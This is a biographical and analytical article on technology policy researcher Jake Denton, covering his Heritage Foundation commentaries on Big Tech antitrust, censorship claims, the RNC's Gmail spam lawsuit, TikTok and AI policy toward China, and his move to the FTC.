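# Jake Denton's career in technology policy

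## Education and the post at the Heritage Foundation

Jake Denton is an American technology policy researcher. Most of what is on record about him concerns two jobs. He was a research associate at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., that publishes policy research and promotes it to lawmakers. There he wrote about large technology companies, the video app TikTok, China and artificial intelligence (AI). Heritage was then urging conservatives to use government power against large technology companies. Denton later became chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He announced the appointment in February 2025, and by that December the FTC was listing Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer.

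### Education and early work

Denton graduated in 2021 from American University in Washington, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). The job-news column in Axios' *Tech Policy* (2025) gives the same year. Neither his FTC biography nor his Heritage page mentions a degree, and his field of study is unclear.

The only source for Denton's working life before Heritage is the FTC's *The Attention Economy Panelist Bios*, a set of speaker biographies for a 2025 event on children's safety online. His entry describes him as leading "digital strategy and political operations at a consulting firm", with successful campaigns for the firm's clients, but it doesn't name the firm or the clients or give dates. Speakers usually supply such entries themselves, so this one is probably weak evidence that the campaigns succeeded. Denton received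 his degree in 2021 and his first known Heritage article appeared in August 2022, so he either held the job for about a year at most or began it as a student.

### Arrival at Heritage and job title

No source gives the day Denton started. His earliest known byline is on the Heritage Foundation's *China Is Infiltrating Kids’ Video Games With Propaganda and Spyware*, a short commentary about the Chinese company Tencent, dated August 15, 2022. It first ran in The Daily Signal, Heritage's news outlet, and is the oldest of the five pieces on The Daily Signal's *Jake Denton* page. Heritage's list of his work has a second page of items older than September 30, 2022, so an earlier piece may exist.

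A byline shows only that Denton had joined Heritage by the time it appeared. His byline appeared on at least seven commentaries between mid-August and December 8, 2022, and a writer working at that rate probably had not been there long before the first one. This inference is weak, because new researchers often spend their first months on other people's reports. Denton also discussed the Tencent article on Heritage's podcast, in the episode *How China Is Taking Control of Video Gaming*. The host, Tim Doescher, introduced him only as someone who "works in the tech policy center".

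Denton's title was research associate, both on his Heritage Foundation author page, *Jake Denton*, and in The Daily Signal. Outside Heritage, the 2023 programme notes for a Radio America podcast interview, *Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle*, also use it. Denton gave his title as "Tech Policy Research Associate" in the financial disclosure he filed on entering government, which is reproduced in ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton*.

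No primary source supports the title of research fellow, which some descriptions give him. Kara Frederick, who later became his director, did hold that title on Heritage's technology team, according to a biography from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. The difference matters a little for judging his seniority. One of his colleagues was a senior research associate, so there was at least one level above Denton's post on the same career track.

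### The Tech Policy Center

The Heritage Foundation's technology unit was first called the Center for Technology Policy. Heritage announced it during the coronavirus pandemic as part of its institute for national security and foreign policy. Its first director was Klon Kitchen, a former national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse. Much of his public work concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which he regarded as an arm of the Chinese state. Heritage promised that the center's proposals would rest on free enterprise and limited government, among other principles.

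Frederick ran the unit, by then the Tech Policy Center, for most or all of Denton's time there. In her federal disclosure, reproduced in ProPublica's *Kara Frederick*, she listed herself as director from May 2021 to January 2025. She may have joined as a research fellow and become director later, since outside writers were still calling her a fellow in 2022. Before joining Heritage, she spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Department of Defense, helped create Facebook's counterterrorism analysis program, and then studied digital surveillance and data privacy at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

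Her small staff included Daniel Cochrane, the senior research associate, and two policy analysts, Will Thibeau and Emma Waters. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Daniel Cochrane*, he worked on censorship, surveillance and the protection of children online, and had come from Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal organisation, where he helped to launch a project that rated large companies on their respect for civil liberties. The Heritage Foundation's *Will Thibeau* lists two commentaries, both from the autumn of 2022, about a whistleblower at Twitter and alleged collusion between government and technology companies. Waters wrote about surrogacy, smartphones and euthanasia as technological shortcuts around human nature, according to The New Atlantis' *Emma Waters*.

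Wes Hodges later led Heritage's technology work, but his earlier role there is less clear. His FTC biography mentions years of coalition-building for Heritage, the think tank American Compass and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. It does not list a job in the Tech Policy Center.

The center published reports and commentary, and its staff gave interviews and testified in Congress. Heritage aimed some of its technology work at parents instead of lawmakers. Denton's author page includes a link, dated January 31, 2024, to Safe Kids Online, a Heritage website with advice on screen time, apps and social media. Frederick also wanted conservatives to have their own programme for AI. At the National Conservatism Conference in July 2024, she called for an "affirmative vision" built on American values, transparency and self-government, according to *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative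 Solutions to Big Tech Dangers* (Pero, 2024).

### The turn against Big Tech

Six months before Denton's first known article, Frederick published the report that set the center's direction, the Heritage Foundation's *Combating Big Tech’s Totalitarianism* (February 2022). In it she called on conservatives to resist a "trend toward totalitarianism in America" that, she argued, the largest technology companies were helping along. She argued first that a handful of corporations now mediated what users read, in increasingly ideological ways, and could change the course of public life by suppressing conservative views. Her evidence included a 2021 poll about the platforms' treatment of a New York Post story on Hunter Biden, the son of Joe Biden.

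Frederick's remedies ranged from antitrust reform to changes in Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Heritage Action (2022), the foundation's sister organisation and lobbying arm, took up the report and said the same day that it would send its two million activists to press for the recommendations in Congress and state capitals.

This was a significant change of method for an institution that had founded its technology center on limited government, but the subjects changed less. Kay C. James, Heritage's president when the center opened, had already named the personal data that companies collect and the need for guardrails on AI as matters for it to work on. Frederick added the view that the companies were political opponents and a readiness to use antitrust law and liability against them. The center kept to that approach while Denton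 was there. In March 2024 it applauded antitrust action against Apple, as noted in the National Security Institute's *Kara Frederick in the News*.

Free-market critics objected quickly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the report imprecise and in places factually wrong, and complained that almost half of it was anecdotes. Much of its criticism concerned the report's definition of "Big Tech". Frederick had included the five largest companies (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) and also others, such as Twitter, TikTok, Snap and Netflix, for their cultural and political influence. Cato answered that Twitter was tiny compared with Google or Amazon and that most Americans did not use it. The list included Netflix but not Disney, even though Disney's streaming service had almost 120 million subscribers and Disney also owned Hulu.

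Frederick's wording partly answers the point about Twitter, because she chose companies for their effect on public debate rather than their size, but it doesn't answer the point about Disney. Its looseness also creates a practical problem, because an antitrust remedy has to identify a market and a firm that dominates it, and "influence on public debate" identifies neither.

Cato also called the main recommendations a retreat from long-established conservative principles. This charge is awkward to dismiss because Heritage's founding announcement for the center ends with a pledge that Heritage does not support policies that depart from free enterprise and limited government. Heritage could reply that the existing rules already favour the companies. Jessica Anderson, then the executive director of Heritage Action, argued that Big Tech had "hidden behind outdated government policy" while it gained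 power over citizens. If she is right, withdrawing a legal protection is hardly big government. The argument works fairly well for Section 230, a protection that Congress granted, but less well for new grounds to sue companies or break them up.

In October 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, published a longer attack. *The Conservative Weaponization of Government Against Tech* named Heritage as a major source of the conservative backlash and observed that the foundation had been more committed to small government only a few years earlier. It quoted a Heritage report that demanded "aggressive reforms", including personal liability for technology executives and investigations of targeted advertising. It also pointed to *Mandate for Leadership*, Heritage's plan for the next Republican president, which proposed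 a ban on TikTok and antitrust action against the big companies. ITIF thought these measures strikingly close to what the companies' critics on the left wanted, even though the left wanted platforms to remove more speech and the right wanted less removed.

ITIF did not treat the grievances as invented. It recounted how Twitter blocked the Hunter Biden story in October 2020 and suspended the newspaper's account, a decision that Twitter's then chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called wrong. It recounted too how Apple and Google dropped the conservative network Parler from their app stores after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, citing violent content, and how Amazon stopped hosting it. By ITIF's account, every elected American official whom a platform had banned or suspended as of March 2023 was a Republican. (That figure alone cannot settle whether the platforms were biased,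 because it leaves out how often each party's politicians broke the rules.)

ITIF disagreed with Heritage about what the remedies would do. A platform that can be sued over its users' posts has a reason to delete anything risky, including lawful political speech, so repealing Section 230 would probably lead to more censorship. If Congress instead kept the protection only for platforms that limit what they remove, those platforms would leave up more spam, harassment and foreign disinformation, and children would see it too. That second result would conflict with Heritage's aims, because it wanted both less moderation of political opinion and more protection for children.

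ITIF also raised a constitutional problem. In 2021, Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting platforms' removal of users or candidates, with fines in Florida of up to $250,000 a day. Industry groups challenged both laws, arguing that platforms have their own free speech rights. Court orders kept the laws from taking effect, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts for a fuller First Amendment analysis. ITIF expected that after a breakup, users would gather on a few large networks again whatever the government did, and that smaller American firms would compete less well abroad. It preferred transparency about moderation, better parental controls and an antitrust policy based on whether consumers are worse off.

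Heritage's reasoning is a better response to Cato than to ITIF. Frederick argues that a few companies hold too much power over public speech, but a reader can fully accept this and still doubt that her remedies would disperse that power. On Section 230 in particular, ITIF has the stronger case.

### After the Tech Policy Center

Frederick left in January 2025 to become a senior policy adviser in the White House, and Denton announced his FTC post the following month. By mid-2025 Heritage had a Center for Technology and the Human Person, with Hodges as acting director. No announcement has surfaced showing whether Heritage renamed the old center or replaced it. The new one covers the same subjects (child safety, censorship, China, competition policy, privacy and AI) and adds bioethics.

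The center continued its antitrust work. Theodore Wold, a former Justice Department official, joined as a visiting fellow to work on state enforcement and anticompetitive practices, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Former DOJ Official Theodore Wold Joins Heritage as Visiting Fellow*. The center sounded friendlier to industry on AI. In a July 2025 statement, Hodges welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan as a call for "a new industrial renaissance" (Heritage Foundation, 2025). On June 1, 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026) named a permanent director, Bret Swanson, who had co-founded the technology research program at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Later that month, the center set out its AI agenda in *Technology and the Human Person* (Heritage Foundation, 2026), which opens with a warning about the temptation to propose "something—anything" in response to the technology.

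Denton's departure from Heritage is poorly documented. His last listed commentary there, on the bill to force the sale of TikTok, is dated April 19, 2024. Heritage now labels him a former research associate but doesn't say when he left. Unlike Frederick's disclosure, Denton's doesn't give the months when his job began and ended.

No commentary by Denton is listed for the roughly ten months from late April 2024 to February 2025. The best evidence of what he did then is indirect. Federal officials must disclose every source of pay above $5,000 in a year, and ProPublica lists only Heritage for Denton. Neither the FTC biography nor the Axios notice of his appointment mentions another employer between Heritage and the agency. He most likely stayed at Heritage for much or all of that time and published little under his own name, but the evidence would also fit if he left earlier and then went some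 time without substantial paid work.

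## Articles and interviews on technology companies and TikTok, 2022 to 2024

Heritage published five short commentaries by Denton between September 30 and December 8, 2022, one of them with a co-author. Most contain more about what the technology companies had done than about what government should do in response. One was about TikTok, as were a long interview he gave that December and his last article for Heritage, in April 2024.

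### Merger fees and antitrust enforcement

Denton's September 30 commentary, *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act Is a Strong Step* (2022), argued that weak antitrust enforcement had let the big companies kill competition, grow close to hostile foreign governments and gather power at the expense of consumers. He wanted conservatives to be the first to support a three-part bill that the House was about to vote on. When Denton joined the FTC, Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the agency's new staff, quoted his complaint about "the government's anemic enforcement of antitrust law" from the commentary's opening sentence, but didn't name the commentary.

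The first part changed the fees that companies pay when they notify the government of a planned merger, which would fall for smaller companies and rise for deals above $1 billion. Denton expected the extra money to pay for lawsuits against Big Tech, and he pitched it to his own side as a resource for "conservative presidential administrations". He also cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the change could cut the deficit by $1.4 billion over five years. The second part required merging companies to disclose foreign subsidies, which he thought would expose the Chinese Communist Party's influence. The third gave state attorneys general more control over which court hears their antitrust cases. His example was Texas's suit against Google, which a federal panel had moved to New York in 2021 over the state's objections.

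The money and the venue rule fit Denton's diagnosis well, since a state or agency that can't afford a long case is unlikely to bring one. The subsidy rule fits less well, because he complained that American companies cooperated with hostile governments, which they can do without taking a subsidy or merging with anyone.

The House passed the package on September 29, and President Biden signed it later that year. The merger fee proposal was easy to support, as the title of Axios' *Mergers fees are the only antitrust common ground* (2022) indicates. *The Bipartisan Consensus on Antitrust and Big Tech* (2022), a post on a Fordham law journal's website that cites Denton's essay, quotes a description of the proposal as among the least controversial antitrust reforms then before Congress. The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group, counts the law as a key accomplishment of Biden's competition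 agenda.

### Censorship claims and a first call for a TikTok ban

Two weeks later, Denton's *Biden Administration Outsourcing Online Censorship of Conservatives* (2022) accused the administration of paying a private group to suppress lawful opinion online, which the Constitution bars the government from doing itself. The group was the Election Integrity Partnership, made up of research centres at Stanford and the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, and the analytics firm Graphika. Denton wrote that it had received millions of dollars in federal grants. He cited a news report that in the 2020 election cycle it had flagged more than 4,800 web addresses, which users had shared over 22 million times on Twitter. He also cited emails, released by Missouri's attorney general, showing more than 45 federal officials in contact with social media companies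 about removing content.

The emails are better evidence than the flag totals because they show officials dealing with the platforms directly. A flag only reports a post to a platform, which then decides what to do, and the totals don't show how many posts were removed or whether the posts were accurate. Denton's main example was Robby Starbuck, a Republican congressional candidate whose name Twitter had blocked from its search results. The article cites nothing that connects the partnership to Twitter's decision.

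A later report by the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Ted Cruz, reached a similar conclusion about the federal cybersecurity agency, which it accused of "essentially outsourcing" the flagging of posts to third parties. The report supports Denton's reading, though it comes from his own side of the dispute. Denton's commentary proposed no legislation and closed on the principle that neither the state nor groups it sponsors should override Americans' constitutional rights. He was just as certain the following summer, after a House Republican released internal Facebook documents, when he said in Aschieris' *'Egregiously Obvious' That Biden Admin Violated First Amendment Rights* (2023) that it was "egregiously obvious" that the administration had violated the First Amendment.

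The Heritage Foundation lists Denton's November 3 commentary as "Government Officials Need To Ban TikTok From Operating in the U.S." Two days earlier, Axios had published *FCC commissioner says government should ban TikTok* (2022), an interview with Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, who wanted the government's foreign investment committee to act against the app.

### The Republican suit over Gmail's spam filter

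In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail sent RNC emails to spam folders because of the RNC's politics. Denton and Hans von Spakovsky, who managed Heritage's election law work, wrote about the case in *Republican National Committee Targets Google Censorship in Lawsuit* (2022), which The Daily Signal ran on November 4 and Heritage on November 8. The article sets out the RNC's claim to have lost more than $2 billion in donations since 2019 and cites a North Carolina State University study that found Gmail marking Republican candidates' emails as spam at a rate 820% higher than Democrats'.

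The RNC's legal theory came from telegraph law. Western Union dominated telegrams in the 19th century and discriminated on political grounds, so many states required telegraph companies to carry everyone's messages on equal terms. The RNC argued that California's version of this "common carrier" rule covered Gmail. However the case ended, von Spakovsky and Denton wanted Congress to pass laws that would make Google more open about its filtering and stop large companies from monopolising such infrastructure.

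A gap in spam rates doesn't show intent. According to AEI's *Spam Filtering, Government Jawboning, and Synergies Between Litigation and Regulation*, Google's explanation was that many Gmail users were themselves marking the RNC's messages as spam. Lawfare raised a more basic objection, that the suit treated an email provider as the sender's agent when it works for the recipient.

A federal judge dismissed the RNC's suit against Google in August 2023. He held that Section 230 protects good-faith spam filtering and that the RNC had not shown enough evidence of bad faith, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*. The RNC amended its complaint and lost again. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on January 16, 2026, in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The judges called the carrier rules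 "an imperfect fit" for email and said the claim would fail even if Google were a common carrier, because filtering is a service to Gmail users and the RNC was not one. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reported this as a ruling that Google isn't a common carrier, which goes further than the opinion. The judges also worried that liability would discourage useful spam filtering. They did not decide whether Google had treated Republicans unfairly.

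In May 2025, when Denton was at the FTC, the Republican House and Senate campaign committees also asked the agency to investigate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Google then changed its policy so that, from September 8, 2026, registered campaigns could become "verified senders" and reach Gmail inboxes if users marked no more than 0.3% of their messages as spam over 14 days, as Greenwood reported in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026). Republican fundraisers welcomed the change, although in 2022 the RNC had complained that an earlier programme of the same name would only subject it to stricter rules.

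### Apple, Twitter and WeChat

The last of Denton's autumn pieces, *Apple May Soon Have To Choose* (2022), began with Elon Musk's claim that Apple had threatened to drop Twitter, which he had just bought, from the App Store. Musk called this a misunderstanding two days later, but Denton argued that the danger remained as long as Apple and Google controlled how people get apps. He wrote that Apple took 30% of in-app payments, had removed rivals to Twitter that allowed freer speech, and was quick to help the Chinese government, for example by removing an app that protesters used in Hong Kong.

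The choice in the title is more speculative. Musk hoped to build an app like WeChat, Tencent's Chinese service for messaging, payments and games. Denton thought China would want to protect WeChat and that Apple "may well be willing" to listen, but he gave no evidence that anyone in Beijing had approached Apple. He called on the next Congress to pass reforms but did not name a bill.

He also faulted Apple for keeping TikTok in its app store after Carr had asked for its removal. So he objected to Apple's power over Twitter but wanted Apple to use the same power against TikTok. These positions are compatible if Apple should use that power only against foreign-controlled apps, but a law limiting app stores' discretion would then need an exception for those apps.

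### The case against TikTok

Denton made his fullest case against TikTok a week later on The Daily Signal's podcast, in Aschieris' *Here's Why TikTok's Days in America May Be Winding Down* (2022). Senator Marco Rubio and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi had just introduced a bill to ban the app nationwide. Denton said almost ten governors had barred it from state devices, and he asked why an app that was unsafe for officials was acceptable on children's phones.

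Denton was most worried about data. He said that children were uploading their faces and that all of it was "just stored in Beijing", where it might lead to identity theft or to misuse of biometric data that nobody could yet foresee, though he also said that "we don't really know their plan". His colleagues Smith and Harding later cited reports, in *Conservatives Have Been Warning About TikTok for Years* (2024), that ByteDance employees in China repeatedly opened US user data and that the company tracked journalists who covered it. This evidence is serious but narrower than Denton's claim, since employees in China could open data that was stored elsewhere.

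His second concern was the app's effect on children. He endorsed Gallagher's phrase "digital fentanyl" and said its feed of pranks, dancing, drugs and sex overstimulated them. He contrasted this with Douyin, ByteDance's version for China, which he described as part shopping channel and part motivational course, with content meant to give young people good role models. He said ByteDance kept the apps separate for a commercial reason, because China would have outlawed one that carried Western content. If so, the American feed seems to be more the result of looser rules than of a plot, and a new owner would have little reason to change it. His argument about data therefore supports a forced sale much better than his argument about children.

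TikTok proposed Project Texas, a plan to keep American users' data in Texas, as a compromise. Denton called it "fake" and "theatrical". He argued that if the app was a tool of the Chinese Communist Party, the party would get the data anyway, through a hidden entry point in the software or through spies. This argument assumes that the party controls the app, which is most of what he needed to prove. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, later made a stronger version of the argument, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Warner Outline Threats Posed by Foreign Adversaries' Weaponization of Americans' Data*. He said that under Project Texas the algorithm, the source code and the engineers who updated them would stay in China, so moving the data would not end ByteDance's control.

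Denton expected Democrats to be harder to persuade than Republicans because Democratic candidates campaigned on TikTok. Sixteen months later, the Democratic-controlled Senate passed a TikTok law and President Biden signed it.

### The divestiture bill in the Senate

By 2024 Congress had moved from proposing a ban to proposing a forced sale, or divestiture. According to Maddox (2024), the new bill prohibited anyone from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless ByteDance sold it to a company outside the "adversary" countries. The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 votes to 65, but it then stalled in the Senate.

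In *Tik, Tok* (2024), first published in Newsweek, Denton urged senators to pass the bill as it stood. Some wanted a full amendment process. He granted that their intentions might be noble but thought amendments would slow the bill and let opponents add provisions designed to kill it. He also criticized Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee and wanted hearings first. She doubted that the bill would survive in court. Denton called this a "pretext" and suggested that she really wanted a win for her own proposal, the GUARD Act. His evidence for that motive, that she kept promoting the act without a Republican cosponsor, was thin.

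Cantwell had good reason to worry about the courts. A law that names one company is open to the charge that Congress is punishing it without a trial, and closing a platform with more than 150 million American users affects speech. Much of her Senate floor speech backing the bill read like an answer to such challenges. She said Congress was not acting to punish ByteDance or TikTok, and that the government had forced Chinese owners to sell American businesses before, including the dating app Grindr. She also called a year "ample time" for a sale. The March version had allowed about six months, and the longer period probably made the bill easier to defend.

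Smith and Harding quoted Heritage's own answer on free speech, Frederick's line that "the First Amendment does not apply to the Chinese Communist Party". That covers a foreign government's rights but not those of the Americans who post and watch videos on the app. A better reply is that they could keep using it under a new owner, as Gallagher argued in *Congress Didn't Ban TikTok*. This argument works only if a sale is possible, and Cantwell acknowledged that China had export controls on the algorithm.

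Denton's article shows why the objectors were uneasy. He listed TikTok's $2.1 million advertising campaign and the users who flooded congressional offices with appeals as signs of the app's dangerous power. He wrote that some of those users made threats. The rest were appealing to Congress about a bill they disliked, as citizens normally do.

### The law and TikTok's new owners

The Senate committee never carried out the process Cantwell had wanted. Denton's article is dated April 19. The next day, the House put the bill into a larger foreign aid package, which the Senate passed on April 23. Biden signed the package on April 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* (2024).

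A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025 (Heritage Foundation, *Heritage Reaffirms Support for Effort to Force Chinese Divestment from TikTok*, 2025). The justices relied on the risk to users' data, the stronger half of Denton's case, and not on what the app showed users.

TikTok nevertheless kept operating. President Trump had tried to ban it in his first term, as DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) recounts, but in 2025 he extended the deadline for its sale several times. Heritage supported his use of tariffs to press China to accept a sale and said that the law required a "full, verifiable, enforceable divestment from Chinese entities".

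The eventual deal fell short of that. TikTok signed an agreement for a US joint venture in December 2025 (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025), and China approved it, according to Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025). In January 2026 a group of investors including Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake took control of the American business. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would still count the venture as foreign-controlled. Users kept the same app, which Techdirt took as a sign that the security fears had been a "moral panic". The fears may instead have been reasonable, and the government may have settled for less than it had demanded.

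The Justice Department concluded in July 2026 that TikTok no longer posed a national security threat. On August 11 the White House lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026). Techdirt objected that a separate law banning TikTok from those devices was still in force and, on a plain reading, still covered the app.

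## Articles and interviews on AI and China, 2023 and 2024

The Heritage Foundation lists only two commentaries by Denton from 2023, both co-written. AI became his main subject that year, first on television and a podcast and then in print. His clearest statement on the dangers of AI is a March 2024 essay about who should control it.

### Screens, television and a podcast

Denton's first article of 2023, *The Tech Trajectory*, is about dependence on screens rather than AI or China. He wrote it with Brenda Hafera of Heritage's Simon Center, and The American Mind published it before Heritage posted it on July 12. They described a dependence that begins when a toddler gets an iPad, grows through games and social media, and ends with dating apps or pornography. They argued that companies encourage it at each age, with points and virtual stickers in children's apps, endless scrolling on Instagram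 and TikTok, and dating apps that resemble slot machines because the next swipe might always be the lucky one.

The design features are real, but there is little evidence for a single path through life. Most of the experts they cite discuss one age group, and none links a child's first tablet to how that person later dates or makes friends.

Denton commented on AI on television at least twice in 2023. In May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of technology companies to discuss AI. According to the caption to Fox News' *Kamala Harris meeting with top tech CEOs to address concerns over AI*, Denton discussed a "PR stunt" ahead of the 2024 election. He also appeared on Fox & Friends First around the time of a classified AI briefing for senators that July. The caption to Fox News' *Senators to attend classified AI briefing as election concerns loom* states that he discussed the political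 implications of AI but does not give his position.

Denton's views are much easier to follow in "Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle", an hour-long Federalist Radio Hour interview with Samuel Mangold-Lenett, distributed by Radio America. They discussed Twitter's new name, X, and Denton said Elon Musk had owned the company for less than a year, so they recorded the interview between late July and late October 2023.

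Mangold-Lenett asked whether breaking up the big technology companies would give China a lead. Denton thought it would do the reverse, according to The Federalist's transcript. He said that if one company employs the hundred best AI developers, they all work towards that company's goal, which is usually to sell more advertising. Splitting the companies would free those developers for more ambitious work. He also wanted to push Chinese companies out of the American market first, since he believed they ignored American law and would win there regardless.

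Mangold-Lenett then suggested that a large Facebook might help American influence abroad, as TikTok helped China's. Denton replied that Facebook was more willing to obey Beijing than Washington, because Congress never punished its executives for lying. He considered the warning about China a lobbyists' talking point. During the 2022 fight over merger fees, he said, tens of millions of dollars were spent telling voters that the bill would let China take over, and only about 39 Republicans voted for it.

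The breakup Denton argued for would give the United States more competition, but not the advantage he attributed to China, a government that sets goals ten to twenty years ahead and directs companies towards them. His point about talent partly addresses the later concern at ITIF about smaller American firms competing abroad, but it leaves out the money and computing power that large AI models need.

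### Early rules for AI

Denton was more hopeful about AI than about social media. He expected AI to speed up research and perhaps help cure cancer, if companies did not waste it on better advertisements. He also thought it would make censorship faster, because software could flag posts that people had to review by hand.

Denton also worried that office workers who mostly pass on information would lose their jobs to AI first. He said they would then take retail jobs from people with fewer skills, who had no lower-skilled work to move into. He said China might automate its factories without caring about lost jobs, but he wanted the United States to win the AI race while keeping to its own principles. He did not say how much of its lead the United States should give up to protect jobs.

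Denton wanted Congress to act at once, even if lawmakers were only 70% confident in a measure. He argued that a mistaken rule would do little damage because few companies had built AI into their business, but that acting late might do a great deal. He compared the risk of delay to what happened at the Colonial Pipeline, whose operator, he said, had to call people out of retirement because its current staff could not restart the line by hand. His main proposal was a law on explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand how a model reached its output. "Show me the AI Explainability Bill," he said, complaining that nobody had written one.

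Early rules carry little risk only if Congress corrects its mistakes, and Section 230, which Heritage wanted to change, dates from 1996. Like people who fear much more powerful AI, Denton argued that control gets harder as systems grow. He said lawmakers could "define the rest of time on earth" by acting early. Yet he called science-fiction scenarios "a huge distraction" for policymakers, though he allowed that they helped people understand doomsday risks. He complained that lawmakers jumped to such scenarios and then ordered studies lasting 18 or 36 months instead of writing a law.

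### The case against working with China

In *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, Frederick and Denton (2023) objected to President Biden's promise to work with "our competitors" to use AI "for good". Denton and his director, Frederick, argued that such work would let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules for the technology. Fox News first published the article, and Heritage's copy is dated October 11.

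Much of their evidence concerned surveillance. They wrote that a state data system in Xinjiang used AI to flag whole categories of people for detention, and that the government was developing software with the company iFlytek to recognise individual voices in phone calls. They counted 296 Chinese surveillance relationships in 96 countries, and said that Huawei had helped build a network of more than 4,000 cameras for Ecuador's police and intelligence services.

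Their second reason was military. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs private technology towards the armed forces. Frederick and Denton cited General Joseph Dunford, who said in 2019, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that companies such as Google working in China gave the Chinese military "a direct benefit". They also pointed to a Pentagon report on Chinese drone swarms and unmanned patrol vessels, and to Chinese plans to use AI to find weak points in American computer systems.

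This is a good case against joint research and against selling China surveillance tools, but a weaker one against talks between governments on AI safety, which need not involve sharing technology. Supporters of such talks argue that both countries would suffer if either lost control of a powerful system, if terrorists obtained one, or if military software misread an event and started a war. Enemies can reduce such dangers without sharing values, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear weapons.

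China and the United States reached some agreement soon afterwards. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. A year later Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment is easy to verify, and China could use talks to gain time or information. But those are reasons to choose the topics carefully, and Frederick and Denton's premise that cooperation needs "a common vision" rules out more cooperation than their evidence justifies.

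### Three proposals for American leadership

Frederick and Denton's first proposal was that the United States take a larger part in the international bodies that set technical standards, where China had been gaining influence. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, made a similar recommendation in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (2025), calling for the government to put more time and money into the International Organization for Standardization. She also stressed working with allies, about whom Frederick and Denton said little.

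Their second proposal was that American companies make parts of their AI open source, so that outsiders could find and fix possible malicious uses. Makers of open-source AI publish its code or trained model for others to use, though many publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They argued that early release would also help American technology become the world's standard before China's did. Their example was the smaller version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI at first held back the full model because it feared misuse, so the example shows caution as much as openness.

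The third proposal was for Congress to promote explainable AI, so that people affected by a system could audit it. This makes sense when a bank or an employer can't say why its software rejected someone. It does less to address the abuse they cited as a warning, Chinese algorithms that secretly sort people by ethnicity, because the officials who order such a system know what it does. The people it sorts need legal rights as well as an explanation.

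Frederick continued to support this programme in the July 2024 speech that Pero reported, saying that exporting technology with American values would create "a bulwark" against Chinese language models.

### Denton's essay on closed AI

Denton made a much broader case for openness in *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab*, an essay in Compact magazine that Heritage dates to March 11, 2024. He began with Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, of betraying its mission when it changed from a nonprofit into a business.

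Denton agreed, writing that Silicon Valley had grown by sharing code, as with Linux, Firefox and Android, and that OpenAI had abandoned that tradition when it restructured in 2019. By 2023, a $10 billion investment from Microsoft had turned a research lab into a company worth more than $80 billion. This account treats seeking profit and keeping models secret as one change, but a nonprofit can also keep its models secret, and Meta, one of the companies Heritage was fighting, published its Llama models.

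Denton's example of the harm from closed-source AI, which outsiders can use only through its owner's service, was Google's chatbot, Gemini. It had failed to produce images of white people and had given other answers that he considered "aggressively woke". Denton argued that without access to Gemini's training data and algorithms, nobody outside Google could tell where the bias came from or how the company would correct it. He had a point, since outsiders could not check Google's explanation when it paused the image feature and blamed its own tuning.

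However, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal or remove its bias. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, but Knight found that it praised the Chinese government when asked about human rights abuses. The American company Perplexity tried to train the bias out of its own copy. Knight took that attempt as a sign that the party's influence is hard to remove, probably because some of it comes from censored text in the training data. To serve Denton's purpose, a company would have to publish its data and training methods too.

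To show how fast AI was spreading, he then cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which a third of organisations already used generative AI, which produces text and images, and a Conference Board study in which 56% of workers used it on the job. He wrote that a business that adopted a closed model was inviting in a "trojan horse" that could change its practices and values almost undetectably. The figures are evidence that many people used the tools, but not that the tools had changed any company's values. They also undercut what he had said on the podcast a few months earlier, when he asked his host to name one company that was really integrating AI commercially. If the surveys were right, the period when AI would be easy to regulate was already ending.

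Denton's best evidence was a quote from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Musk's complaint. Nadella had said that if OpenAI vanished, Microsoft would still have the intellectual property, the people, the computing power and the data, and that "we are below them, above them, around them."

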